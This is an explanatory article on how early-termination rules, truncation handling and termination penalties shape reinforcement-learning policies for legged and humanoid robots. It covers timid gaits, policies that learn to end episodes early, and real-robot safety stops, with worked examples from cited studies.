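# How Early Termination Rules Shape Reinforcement Learning Policies for Robots: Timid Behaviour and Hardware Damage

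## How an episode ends and what the learner is told

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for each action, and adjusts itself to get a higher total. Early termination means ending a practice run because of the state the learner has reached. For example, a run may stop when a simulated robot topples over, instead of continuing with the robot on its back.

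Reinforcement learning has replaced much of the hand-written control in humanoid robots. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), engineers run many simulations of the robot, from which a neural network learns a "policy" that turns feedback from the surroundings into movement. Kuindersma, of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told the magazine that such a policy now handles balance, body coordination and collision avoidance, and that his team no longer needs to model a leg as an inverted pendulum.

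The engineers also list the states that end a run early. This list, called the termination rule, saves computing time by stopping runs that have already failed. It also changes which behaviour collects the most reward, and therefore how the trained robot moves.

### The learning loop

*HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that makes the 29-degree-of-freedom version of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot copy human movements, including dances and martial-arts kicks. The policy was trained entirely in simulation and then controlled the real robot without further training.

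An episode is one practice run, from a starting state to an ending. It consists of short steps, 50 per second on the real G1. The robot's state at each step is its full physical situation, including joint positions, velocities and contacts with the ground. A real robot cannot measure all of this, so the policy, the learned rule that chooses each action, works from an observation. For HoloMotion-1, the observation includes the direction of gravity relative to the body, the rotation rate, the joint angles and speeds, the previous action, and the reference motion for the next ten steps. The action here is a set of target joint positions, and a simple controller at each joint converts the gap between target and actual position into a torque. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, which is a single number.

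The reward in HoloMotion-1 is the sum of eight positive terms and four penalties. Seven of the positive terms grow as the robot's movement gets closer to the reference. The eighth is a survival bonus of 0.1 for every step on which the episode has not been terminated. A step of perfect tracking with no penalties earns 8.1.

The learner tries to raise the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

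G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. Suppose it is 0.99 and the robot earns a reward of 1 on every step forever. The return is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead is weighted by about 0.61, and a reward ten seconds ahead by less than 0.01. The value of a state is the return the learner expects from it under its current policy. In this simplified case, a robot standing firmly has a value near 100. Whether a robot halfway through a fall has a lower value depends on how the fall affects its later rewards, which depends partly on whether the fall ends the episode.

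### Termination, truncation and reset

Many reinforcement learning programs connect to their simulators through Gymnasium, an open-source library with a standard interface. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) define termination as a signal that depends on the state reached. It usually marks success or failure at the task, but any condition of the state can trigger it.

Reinforcement learning theory commonly assumes that the learner acts forever, so termination is usually represented as an absorbing state with zero reward. Every action taken there leads back to the same state and earns nothing, so the state's value is 0. If the robot from the example above falls at the end of step 50, its return from the start is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39.5, compared with 100 for a robot that stays up. The difference of 60.5 consists entirely of rewards the robot missed after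 falling, with no separate penalty for the fall.

Truncation means ending an episode at a time limit even though the task could have continued. If the same robot is still upright when time runs out at step 50, the learner should include the value of what would have followed. It multiplies its estimate of the last state's value, 100, by 0.99⁵⁰ and adds the resulting 60.5 back to the return. Two robots with identical records up to step 50 therefore receive very different returns if one episode is terminated and the other truncated, and a program that confuses the two gives its learner the wrong returns.

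The resulting behaviour also differs. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that has to complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the car should optimise its driving for those laps alone. It may cross the line on a course that would put it into the wall a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its reward. If the end is a truncation, the car has an incentive to drive as though the race were continuing. It collects somewhat less reward within the set laps but finishes them more safely and sustainably.

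Whether an ending counts as termination or truncation depends partly on what the designer takes the task to be. *Handling Time Limits*, from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, classes a robot falling down as termination but a robot going out of bounds as truncation, even though both are facts about the state. The foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that such a boundary is a physical restriction of the set-up and not part of the task. By the same reasoning, a time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, and the learner then needs to observe the remaining time.

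In practice, a single setting can determine whether the end of an episode counts as truncation or failure. In the example configuration on the *Terminations* page of mjlab, a robot-training framework, a time-out is flagged as truncation. A condition named "fallen", which fires when the tilt exceeds 1.0 radian (about 57 degrees), has no flag and so counts as failure. Papers use the terms more loosely. Chen and colleagues, for example, list reaching the maximum episode length under "termination". In what follows, early termination always means an ending triggered by the state, and truncation means one triggered by the time limit.

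A reset puts the robot or simulator back into a starting state after either termination or truncation. Because both endings need a reset, they were easy to confuse when Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, reported a single signal called "done", as it did before version 0.26. The Farama Foundation explains that this signal meant only that the environment needed a reset, but many programs took it to mean that no more reward was to come. The library now reports termination and truncation separately. Many simulations can also run side by side (Chen and colleagues ran 8,192 at once), and *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes how each one that ends must be reset before it can take another action.

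A reset determines where the next episode begins and carries no reward of its own. HoloMotion-1 places the robot near the reference pose, with random shifts of up to 5 centimetres in horizontal position and 0.1 radian in each joint. A designer could also separate termination from the reset, so that reward stops counting when the robot falls but the robot stays on the floor and continues from there.

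### Stopping a real robot

Termination rules do not carry over to the real robot. NVIDIA's *G1 Whole-Body Tracker*, a guide to taking a policy from simulation to a real G1, describes the file that engineers export for the robot. The file contains the computation of observations, the policy network and the processing of actions, but no termination conditions. If the trained robot tips past the angle that ended its episodes in training, the policy keeps issuing commands.

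At that point, the robot is protected by a runtime safety stop, a limit or shutdown that acts on the real machine in use, regardless of what the policy was trained on. NVIDIA's guide relies on an operator who holds the controller and can press a button at any time. It warns that policies can cause violent motions when the robot loses balance, and it tells the operator to lower the robot from a gantry while control passes to the policy over several seconds.

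Automatic checks can also sit between the policy and the motors. UniLab's *Hardware Safety Layers* calls for software that rejects commands that are not finite numbers, clamps joint targets to their permitted range, limits how far a target may jump in one step, and falls back to a safe target when the policy stops sending commands. Another monitor raises a fault when roll or pitch leaves the operating range. In UniLab's guide *G1 Whole-Body Motion Tracking on Hardware*, the robot's own controller holds these thresholds, and engineers test them independently of the policy.

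A project can therefore use a tilt limit twice, perhaps at the same angle. In the simulator, the limit shapes the policy because crossing it ends the episode and removes any later rewards. On the robot, it stops the run after training has finished, so it doesn't change the policy.

The two also differ in what follows, because nothing more happens in an absorbing state, while a stopped robot may still move. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the manual for its legged robot RBQ, explains that the emergency button puts all joints into high damping. The joints then resist outside forces but accept no commands, and the robot may sink to the floor. The manual advises users to allow up to about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground. The legs do not lock once the power is off, so the robot can still slide or roll on a slope or staircase.

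Two-legged robots are harder to stop safely. A report on humanoid standards from the engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that braking every joint and cutting the power is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but a humanoid in a locked pose may well fall over. A humanoid that is already moving can need additional movements to reach a stable position, and these can create new hazards. As of June 2026, ISO, the international standards body, had reached only a committee draft of its safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Stopping such a robot takes skilled control, and a policy gets no training in this if all its episodes end at the first loss of balance.

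### A current rule in full

HoloMotion-1 has one of the simpler termination rules in current use. An episode ends when it reaches the time limit or when any of three conditions holds.

The first condition compares two gravity vectors, one for the robot and one for the reference motion at the same instant. Each is an arrow of length 1 that points straight down as seen from the body. The episode ends if the tips of the arrows are more than 0.8 apart. The tips of two such arrows at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so the threshold is about 47 degrees. The condition detects a robot that is toppling while the reference stands upright. It does not detect differences in heading, since turning about the vertical axis leaves the direction of gravity relative to the body unchanged.

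The second quantity is height. The episode ends if the pelvis, either ankle or either wrist is more than 0.25 metres above or below its height in the reference motion. A robot fails this check if it sinks to its knees, or if it leaves its foot on the ground when the reference motion is a kick. A hand at the right height passes even if it is far off to the side.

The third condition ends the episode when the pelvis is more than 0.25 metres from its reference position in any direction. It catches drift, and it is strict. If the reference walks at one metre per second and the robot stands still, even perfectly balanced, the episode ends on the thirteenth step, about a quarter of a second in. Chen and colleagues switched off the reward for absolute position in their main experiments, and the remaining terms score only velocities and how the body parts are arranged relative to one another. The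 main incentive to stay near the reference position is therefore that straying ends the episode.

All three conditions measure how far the robot departs from the reference, so the rule has no fixed definition of a fall. The real G1 could crawl and sit under this policy, postures that a simple minimum-height rule might have ruled out.

The termination rule has no limits on torque, impact or heat. A robot that follows a kick exactly stays well inside every threshold, even if a motor is at its limit and a foot slams into the floor. The reward partly makes up for this. It subtracts 10 per step for each joint outside its permitted range, which is more than a perfect step adds, and a small amount for joint acceleration. It also subtracts 0.1 for each undesired contact above a force threshold, however far the force exceeds it. It has no term for temperature. A policy can also offset a penalty with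 reward from later in the episode, which it cannot do after a termination.

These omissions were a choice, because Chen and colleagues trained in the simulation framework Isaac Lab. Its *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* contains ready-made conditions that end an episode when a joint controller commands more torque than the actuator can deliver or when a contact force exceeds a set limit, though it has none for heat. Leaving out torque and impact does not show that the policy harms the robot, which performed dances and kicks on real hardware. But the published evaluation could hardly reveal such harm, because all four of its measures concern tracking. The success rate of 97.55 per cent, for instance, is the share of simulated test clips in which the height of the robot's root stayed within 0.25 metres of the reference throughout.

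Adding a condition to a rule of this kind can only enlarge the set of states that end an episode. Isaac Lab, for example, joins all conditions with a logical "or" (*Source code for omni.isaac.lab.managers.termination_manager*). If a rule has too many conditions, or thresholds that are too tight, it ends episodes in states from which the robot could have recovered or learned something. The policy may then become timid, giving up task performance to lower its chance of being terminated, or it may never get far enough into the task to learn it. If a rule has too few conditions, the robot can keep collecting reward in states that would damage a real machine, and the policy may come to depend on those states if they help with the task. A single rule can have both faults if it stops a balanced robot that has fallen a step behind but lets another keep running while it wears out its gears.

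## How an ending enters the value estimate

While an episode is running, the learner cannot calculate its return, because most of the rewards are still to come. It receives one reward per step and estimates the rest. Early termination replaces that estimate with zero. Whether the robot learns to stay up or to fall depends on the rewards it would have collected by continuing.

### The one-step target

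After each step, the learner computes a target y for the value of the state it has just left:

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

The reward for the step is r, and s′ is the state the step led to. V(s′) is the learner's current estimate of that state's value, and γ discounts it because the state is one step ahead. Using this estimate in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. The flag d is 1 if the step terminated the episode and 0 otherwise. A truncated step has d = 0, like any ordinary step, so its target still includes γV(s′). When a step terminates the episode, its target is only r.

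The learner then moves V(s), its estimate for the old state, partway towards y. The difference y − V(s) is called the temporal-difference error, and it is positive if the step went better than expected. Some algorithms also use this error to adjust the policy. PPO, a common choice for legged robots, makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

Suppose the robot earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and the learner already values standing at 100. An ordinary step gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the estimate stays the same. If the robot falls and the episode terminates, the target is 1 and the error is −99. PPO usually also passes each error back to earlier actions, multiplying it by γλ for every step back, where λ is another number below 1. With λ = 0.95, the action ten steps before the fall still receives about −54.

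### When falling pays

A reward of c on every step forever is worth c/(1 − γ). Termination removes all rewards after the current step, which are worth γc/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot loses 99 by falling.

If every step instead gives a reward of −1, as might happen if the reward consisted only of penalties for energy use and jerky movement, carrying on forever is worth −100. Falling at once is worth −1, so the robot gains 99 by falling. A designer can add a termination penalty P, which brings the return from falling to −1 − P. Falling is then worse than carrying on only if P exceeds 99. The threshold is the same for a later fall, because the delay discounts the termination penalty and the avoided step penalties by the same factor.

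The threshold changes with the discount factor and the policy. At γ = 0.999 it is 999. At γ = 0.99, an untrained policy that thrashes its joints and loses 3 per step would need a termination penalty above 297. A termination penalty large enough for a well-trained policy can therefore be too small at the start of training. The same problem can occur when rewards are mostly positive. In HoloMotion-1, the per-step penalty for one joint outside its permitted range exceeds the reward for perfect tracking, so a policy that could not correct that joint would get a higher return by ending the episode.

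*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) tested the effect on a simulated double pendulum that has to balance upright. The original reward is positive, with a maximum of 10 per step. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was above zero, and trained 12 learners from different random seeds for 2,000 episodes each. A PPO-based learner that used a value of zero after termination scored 5,501 on average with the original rewards and 36 with the shifted ones. The best learners in the study scored about 9,360, so a score of 36 means that the pendulum fell almost immediately. This happened in every run, as the standard deviation across the 12 runs was only 0.1.

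Kobayashi notes that, in theory, such an offset should not change the best policy. That is true if the offset also applies to the absorbing state. Here the absorbing state's reward stayed at 0 while the reward in every other state dropped by 10, which made the absorbing state the most attractive one.

Kobayashi also found the effect on a physical robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar. Its task was to swing as far as possible with all its joints moving together. Every reward was negative, and an episode terminated when the highest motor current exceeded 1 ampere both before and after a step. The learner that set the value after termination to zero learned to exceed this limit as fast as possible. Kobayashi ran only three trials per method, but the outcome matches the arithmetic and the simulations.

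Termination can also remove a bad solution. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps how the total score of a simulated pendulum changes with its control settings. Ending episodes when the pendulum tilted more than 2.0 radians from upright removed a false optimum in which it hung downwards. But when the score consisted of costs, the same rule created another false optimum, in which the controller drove the pendulum past the limit to stop the costs from accumulating.

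### Changing the rewards

The most direct fix is to give continuing a positive value, for example by adding a survival bonus at each step. If the average reward per step is −1 without the bonus, any bonus above 1 is enough regardless of the discount factor γ, whereas a termination penalty has to grow as γ increases. A large bonus also affects how cautiously the robot moves.

Another option is to convert each cost into a reward between 0 and 1, for example by replacing a cost c with e⁻ᶜ. The policy can then never gain by ending an episode early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* recommends this as a default because it needs no tuning of a bonus or penalty. However, the conversion slowed optimisation in that paper's pendulum tests. It also makes large costs hard to tell apart, since costs of 5 and 10 become rewards of 0.0067 and 0.00005.

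A cruder approach is to clip each step's net reward so that it can't fall below zero. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains policies with the help of recovery interventions, does this for the four-legged robot Go1, and sets the termination penalty to zero in all the main runs. Clipping removes any incentive to fall, but it also makes a step with a net reward of −0.5 count the same as one with −5. Until the policy finds steps with a positive reward, it has no incentive to stay up either.

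For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, *SafeExplorer* uses a penalty of 1 on the terminating step. At γ = 0.99, this penalty is equivalent to losing about 0.01 of reward on every future step, so it can discourage falling only if the average reward for running is positive or just below zero.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) met a related problem in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, where they trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Their method treats termination as a matter of degree and scales down the reward when the robot exceeds a limit. The scaling also shrinks penalties, so when a violent movement draws too much power, the violation can cancel most of the power penalty. With a hard limit, the penalty vanishes entirely. They rewrote the terms for power, smoothness and stability as bounded rewards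 that are never negative, so that a violation can only reduce the reward.

### Changing the value after termination

Kobayashi left the rewards as they were and changed the value after termination. An absorbing state that paid a reward of r_term forever would be worth r_term/(1 − γ), so using zero amounts to assuming that r_term is zero. His method starts from the ordinary target and subtracts a correction that is never negative:

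y = r + γV(s′) − U

At γ = 0.99 and his default setting, U is about one eighth of the sum of two gaps, one between V(s′) and V(s) and the other between r/(1 − γ) and V(s). Both gaps are zero if the robot was in a steady state when the episode ended, and they grow if the ending came with a sudden change.

The robot in the earlier example receives a reward of −1 per step and has V(s) = −100. If it falls and the value network estimates the fallen state at −120, the first gap is 20 and the second is 0, so U is about 2.5. The target is then −1 − 118.8 − 2.5, or about −122, which is worse than the −100 from carrying on. If the value after termination were set to zero, the target would be −1.

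The method depends on the network's estimate for the fallen state, and that estimate is partly a guess. No episode continues from there, so the learner never computes a target for it. Kobayashi measured how much this matters by including a learner that used the estimate without any correction, as if every termination were a truncation. He also repeated the experiment with a second learner based on SAC, another common algorithm. These are the average scores for the double pendulum in the simulator MuJoCo:

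| Value used after termination | PPO-based, positive rewards | PPO-based, negative rewards | SAC-based, positive rewards | SAC-based, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Network's estimate | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Network's estimate minus U | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

The scores vary widely between seeds, often by several thousand, so the smaller differences mean little. But setting the value after termination to zero failed completely with negative rewards under both algorithms, and the uncorrected estimate failed under PPO with both positive and negative rewards. Relabelling falls as truncations therefore doesn't reliably solve the sign problem. Kobayashi suggests that SAC did better because it doesn't use the value after termination when it updates the policy, and because it takes the lower of two value estimates.

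On the hanging robot, the uncorrected estimate led to repeated overcurrent failures because neither the reward nor the target discouraged them. Only the learner with the correction achieved the synchronised swing. However, the correction is a heuristic and can cause too much exploration. In a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, the SAC-based learner scored 66 with the correction and 135 without it.

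### Time limits recorded as failures

If a program records a timeout as a termination, it sets d = 1 for a robot that is still standing. The target for that state is then 1 instead of 100. On other visits to the same state, the target includes future rewards, so the learned value is an average of the two.

The size of the error depends on the time limit. Suppose the robot always stands until the limit of T steps, and its observations don't show how much time has passed. One step in T then has a target of 1, and the value estimate settles at 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)). With γ = 0.99, this is about 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps and 34 for a limit of 50. At each timeout, PPO also passes a large negative error back to the preceding actions, even though the robot did nothing wrong.

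With negative rewards, the error is reversed, and the learner overvalues a timeout because it appears to end future penalties. Kobayashi simulated a robot arm reaching for a target, among other tasks, and treated time limits as terminations. When the value after termination was set to zero, the arm did worse if all its rewards were positive. He suggests that the learner kept exploring after the arm had reached the target because ending there appeared to be worth nothing.

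In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) tested two remedies. They let the learner observe the remaining time in tasks that really last a fixed time, and they bootstrapped at the timeout when the limit existed only to vary the learner's experience.

They illustrated the difference with a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and an episode lasts at most three steps. A learner that treated timeouts as terminations always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it. One that observed the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed where it was. A learner that bootstrapped at timeouts always headed for the goal worth 50.

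The learning target explains the first result. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. In any cell further away, a third of the steps run into the time limit, so the learner includes the next cell's value only two times out of three. Each of these cells is therefore worth −1 plus ⅔ × 0.99 times the next cell's value. A cell five moves from the larger goal is worth 6.9, less than the 19 available next to the smaller goal. If the learner bootstraps at timeouts, the same cell is worth 43.1.

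Pardo and colleagues then compared standard PPO with a version that bootstraps at timeouts, using Hopper and Walker2d, simulated robots with one and two legs. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps, while test episodes could run for a million. The bootstrapping version clearly outperformed standard PPO across ten seeds, even when standard PPO trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. In another run, a Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Bootstrapping also produced a large gain in a task with no terminal states, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another.

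Counting a timeout as a termination can continue to distort value estimates after the policy has changed. Many algorithms store past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly. As a robot improves, it reaches the time limit in different states, so the old endings in the buffer no longer match its behaviour. In a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, a larger buffer sharply reduced performance when timeouts counted as terminations, but made almost no difference when the algorithm bootstrapped at timeouts.

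If the time limit is part of the task, the best policy may end the episode in a state that is unsafe for a real robot. When Pardo and colleagues gave their Hopper agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes the same hazard for a legged robot that earns its main reward for being at a target when the episode ends. Without a safeguard in the reward, the policy learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. A real robot would crash if it did this, since no reset follows.

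Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the bootstrapping experiment in *Learning to Locomote* with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different simulator. They averaged ten runs per task and limited episodes to 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping at timeouts improved the results significantly, most clearly for the four-legged Ant and for HalfCheetah, which reached the time limit more readily than the others. HalfCheetah had no termination for falling in these tests, so a learner without bootstrapping wrongly assigned zero future value at the end of every episode. Hopper and Walker2D fall more easily, and zero is the right value after a fall.

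*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that bootstrapping at timeouts raised walking robots' total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on both flat and rough terrain and greatly reduced the error in the value estimates. The robots could learn to walk without it, which helps explain why the mistake of omitting it can go unnoticed for a long time.

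### Current practice

*rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a library that computes learning targets on graphics processors, with separate flags for termination and truncation. The termination flag removes V(s′) from the target. Either flag also stops errors from passing back into the previous episode, which matters because the library stores episodes end to end.

Storing episodes this way can cause another error, because the entry after a truncated step is the first state of a new episode. If the program uses that state's value as V(s′), it gives a robot cut off mid-stumble the value of a robot that has just been reset. Zehnder's library requires the calling program to supply the value of the true final state. It treats a pause in data collection as a third case, since the episode continues afterwards and the learner must still bootstrap from the next state.

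Other current code still treats termination and truncation as the same ending. Zehnder could not compare his handling of truncation with that of PufferLib 3.0, a library built for very fast training, because PufferLib's routine takes a single "done" flag and has no way to supply a value at a timeout. The baseline methods in *SafeExplorer* distinguish the two, assigning a cost of 1 to each unhealthy termination and none to a truncation.

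Mistakes in this part of a program rarely cause a crash. Zehnder warns that they usually produce finite, plausible numbers, so a test that looks only for invalid values will miss them. He checks each routine against a slower, independent version of the same calculation.

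## Why the threat of termination makes a policy cautious

Even when falling never increases its total reward, a robot has to choose between ways of moving that differ in reward and risk. The more future reward the robot would lose by falling, the more speed or progress the best policy gives up to avoid it.

### The price of termination

Suppose a robot has two gaits. With the slow gait, it earns a reward of r_s per step and never falls. With the fast gait, it earns a higher reward, r_f, but each step has a probability p of ending the episode and incurring a termination penalty of K.

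The slow gait has a value of V_s = r_s/(1 − γ). If the robot takes one fast step and then returns to the slow gait, its expected return is

r_f − pK + γ(1 − p)V_s

The robot always collects r_f. It pays the penalty with probability p, and it goes on to collect the value of the slow gait only if it stays up. A slow step in the same position gives r_s + γV_s, so the fast step is better only if

p < (r_f − r_s) / (γV_s + K)

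The same condition determines which gait is better if the robot never switches between them. The numerator is the extra reward from a fast step. The denominator is the future reward lost through termination plus the penalty.

Take r_s = 1, r_f = 1.5 and γ = 0.99. Termination then costs 99 without a penalty, as before, so the fast gait wins if its risk is below 0.5/99, or 0.505 per cent per step. A survival bonus, a termination penalty or a larger discount factor lowers this limit:

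| Setting | Price of termination | Highest acceptable risk per step | Average time between falls at that risk (50 steps per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or penalty | 99 | 0.505% | 4 seconds |
| Survival bonus of 1 | 198 | 0.253% | 8 seconds |
| Survival bonus of 5 | 594 | 0.084% | 24 seconds |
| Termination penalty of 100 | 199 | 0.251% | 8 seconds |
| No bonus or penalty, γ = 0.999 | 999 | 0.050% | 40 seconds |

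The first row shows that termination can be a weak deterrent. A robot that falls over every five seconds is following the best available policy if it earns 50% more reward while upright.

A survival bonus raises the reward of both gaits equally, so the fast gait's advantage stays at 0.5 while the loss from falling grows. A bonus of b adds γb/(1 − γ) to that loss. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 has the same effect as a termination penalty of 99. In a task without a time limit, all policies rank the same under both schemes because the returns differ only by a constant.

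Any other reward that the robot can collect just by staying upright adds to what it loses on termination in the same way, whether or not the designer thinks of it as a survival bonus. In HoloMotion-1, the explicit bonus is little more than 1 per cent of the reward for a perfect step, so nearly all of the loss comes from the tracking rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the acceptable risk unchanged if there is no termination penalty. If there is a penalty and it stays the same, its size relative to the rewards falls to a tenth of what it was.

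A survival bonus also needs a test of whether the robot has survived, and the wrong test can make ending the episode more rewarding than continuing it. *PhySA* (2026) describes such a mistake. Humanoid-v5, a standard simulated humanoid, earns its bonus while its height is at least 1.1 metres. The same threshold remained in the code for Unitree's G1, which has a standing height of 0.793 metres, so the G1 never earned the bonus and lost 10 on every step. If that loss continued forever, ending the episode would avoid a discounted future loss of 990 at γ = 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.610 metres raised the rate at which the G1 earned the bonus from 0 to 94.1 per cent.

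### When caution is what the designer wants

If the fast gait's risk is above the limit, a policy maximises its objective by choosing the slow gait. Whether the designer is happy with that choice depends on how well the reward lost through termination matches the real harm of a fall.

Suppose the designer would accept one fall an hour in exchange for the extra speed. An hour contains 180,000 steps, so the total loss from termination should be 0.5 × 180,000 = 90,000. Almost all of that loss would have to come from the termination penalty. A penalty of 100, though 100 times the reward for a step, leads to a policy that tolerates a fall every eight seconds, which is too often for an expensive machine on a hard floor.

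A termination rule can also err in the opposite direction by penalizing a harmless event as heavily as a crash, as when it stops a balanced robot for lagging slightly behind its reference motion.

Another problem is that p depends on the policy's skill, which changes during training. Suppose that a robot practised in the fast gait would fall on only 0.1 per cent of steps. The fast gait would then be worth 136, compared with 100 for the slow gait. But if the robot falls on 2 per cent of steps in its first attempts, the fast gait is worth only 50. The learner shifts towards the slow gait, gets less practice at the fast one and may never improve enough for the fast gait to be worth more. In that case, the policy's timidity lowers its return even on the objective it was trained to maximise.

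### A penalty that enforces a rule

Sometimes the designer wants to forbid a state altogether instead of penalising it. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows when termination can achieve this. The paper starts with a constrained problem, in which the learner must maximise its total reward over H steps while keeping its total cost at or below a limit C. The cost might be 1 for every step in a forbidden area.

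The paper's second problem has no constraint. Instead, the episode ends in an absorbing state as soon as the total cost exceeds C, and the learner receives a terminal reward r_e. According to Proposition 1, if r_e is low enough, the best policy for this terminated problem is also the best policy for the constrained one.

A policy that obeys the constraint never triggers the termination, so it earns the same return in both problems. A policy that breaks the constraint earns its rewards up to that point plus the terminal reward r_e. If r_e is low enough, every policy that breaks the constraint does worse than the best policy that obeys it. For example, if an episode has 1,000 steps and each reward is between 0 and 1.5, no policy can collect more than 1,500 before it breaks the constraint. Any r_e below −1,500 is therefore low enough, and lowering it further changes nothing. The proof requires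 at least one policy that obeys the constraint.

How much reward the policy gives up depends on the constraint. Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best unconstrained policy would satisfy it anyway. A minimum body height is often loose for a running robot, because it can't run lying down. A tight constraint changes the best policy. For example, when lava lies across the shortest route to a goal, a rule against touching it forces a detour. Only a tight constraint requires the policy to give up reward, and this is the rule's intended effect.

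Proposition 1 does not discount later rewards. With discounting, a penalty has less effect the longer it takes for a mistake to end in failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) accounts for this delay in a setting where every action has a certain outcome. An unsafe state there is absorbing and costs the learner C on every step forever. If failure follows an unsafe action within H steps, the paper's argument implies that C must exceed

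(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. Suppose these are 1.5 and 0, with γ = 0.99. If the robot hits the ground half a second after its mistake, C must be above 0.43, which is equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 43. If the robot walks onto a narrowing beam and falls five seconds later, the equivalent penalty is about 1,700.

According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), some finite penalty is always enough to produce a policy that avoids failure wherever it is still avoidable. No penalty can help once failure is unavoidable, which can happen before the robot has failed. For example, a robot halfway through a fall may not have touched the ground, even though no action can save it.

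### When every useful action carries some risk

Sun and colleagues prove Proposition 1 for a deterministic problem, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. A policy that starts from a given state therefore either always breaks the constraint or never does. A real robot can slip on any step, so every policy that moves the robot has some chance of incurring the penalty.

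To see what this changes, give the robot from the first example a third option. It can stand still, which earns nothing and carries no risk. The slow gait still earns 1 per step but now falls on 0.01 per cent of steps, or about once every three minutes. The fast gait earns 1.5 and falls on 0.1 per cent of steps. With γ = 0.99, the best policy depends on the termination penalty as follows:

- Below about 460, the robot should use the fast gait.
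- Between about 460 and 10,000, it should use the slow gait.
- Above 10,000, it should stand still.

A slow step earns a reward of 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of incurring the penalty, so the expected loss cancels the reward when the penalty reaches 10,000. Above that limit, the robot avoids falling by never moving. The deterministic problem has no such limit, so a designer could make the penalty as large as they liked.

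Sun and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they varied r_e in three simulated navigation tasks, where a point or a car had to collect rewards while avoiding hazards. Lower terminal rewards led to more conservative policies, which ran into fewer hazards but earned slightly less reward. They warn that a very low r_e may cause too much caution, and they used only −10 in their mazes and −1 elsewhere. Proposition 1 alone would not predict this effect, since any r_e below the threshold should give the same best policy. The effect could come from random elements in the tasks or from imperfect learning, and the results can't separate the two because both were present.

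Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate how large a penalty has to be when outcomes are random. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. The penalty that guarantees such a policy, whatever the other rewards are, is

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

unless the worst ordinary reward is already more negative than this. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected time to reach any ending, over all policies and starting states. C, which has a different meaning here from the cost limit above, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 if outcomes are certain and approaches 0 as they become more random. With rewards between 0 and 1, D = 1,000 and C = 0.1, the penalty would have to be 10,000.

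In the simplest example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an unsafe state is one step from the start and a goal is two steps away. Each step carries a penalty of 1. If outcomes are certain, the learner prefers the unsafe state because it is closer, unless the penalty for entering it exceeds 2. The penalty needed to keep the learner out of the unsafe state grows as outcomes become more random. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their threshold as exact, but in this example a smaller penalty based on C alone also produced safe policies.

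The theory covers only policies that are certain to end the episode eventually, and it rests on the assumption that all others have an unboundedly low value. This excludes standing still, which a walking robot can often do indefinitely. By the definition above, no policy is safer than standing still, so a penalty chosen purely to minimise the chance of falling would favour it.

Large penalties can also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Reaching the goal earned 1, each step cost 0.1, and the penalty for entering the lava ranged from 0 to 5. Learners with larger penalties took longer to settle on a policy.

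### Standing still as a local optimum

A robot can learn to stand still even if walking well would earn more, as long as standing earns more than walking badly. Suppose standing earns a survival bonus of b per step and walking earns b + 1. At γ = 0.99, walking is better only if the robot can take more than about 99b steps between falls, which is 99 steps for a bonus of 1 and 495 for a bonus of 5.

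Early in training, a policy that falls every 20 steps would earn a higher return by standing still if the bonus is above about 0.2. With a bonus of 1, standing still is better even than walking 30 steps between falls. Standing still is then a local optimum, meaning every small change to the policy lowers the return even though a very different policy would earn more.

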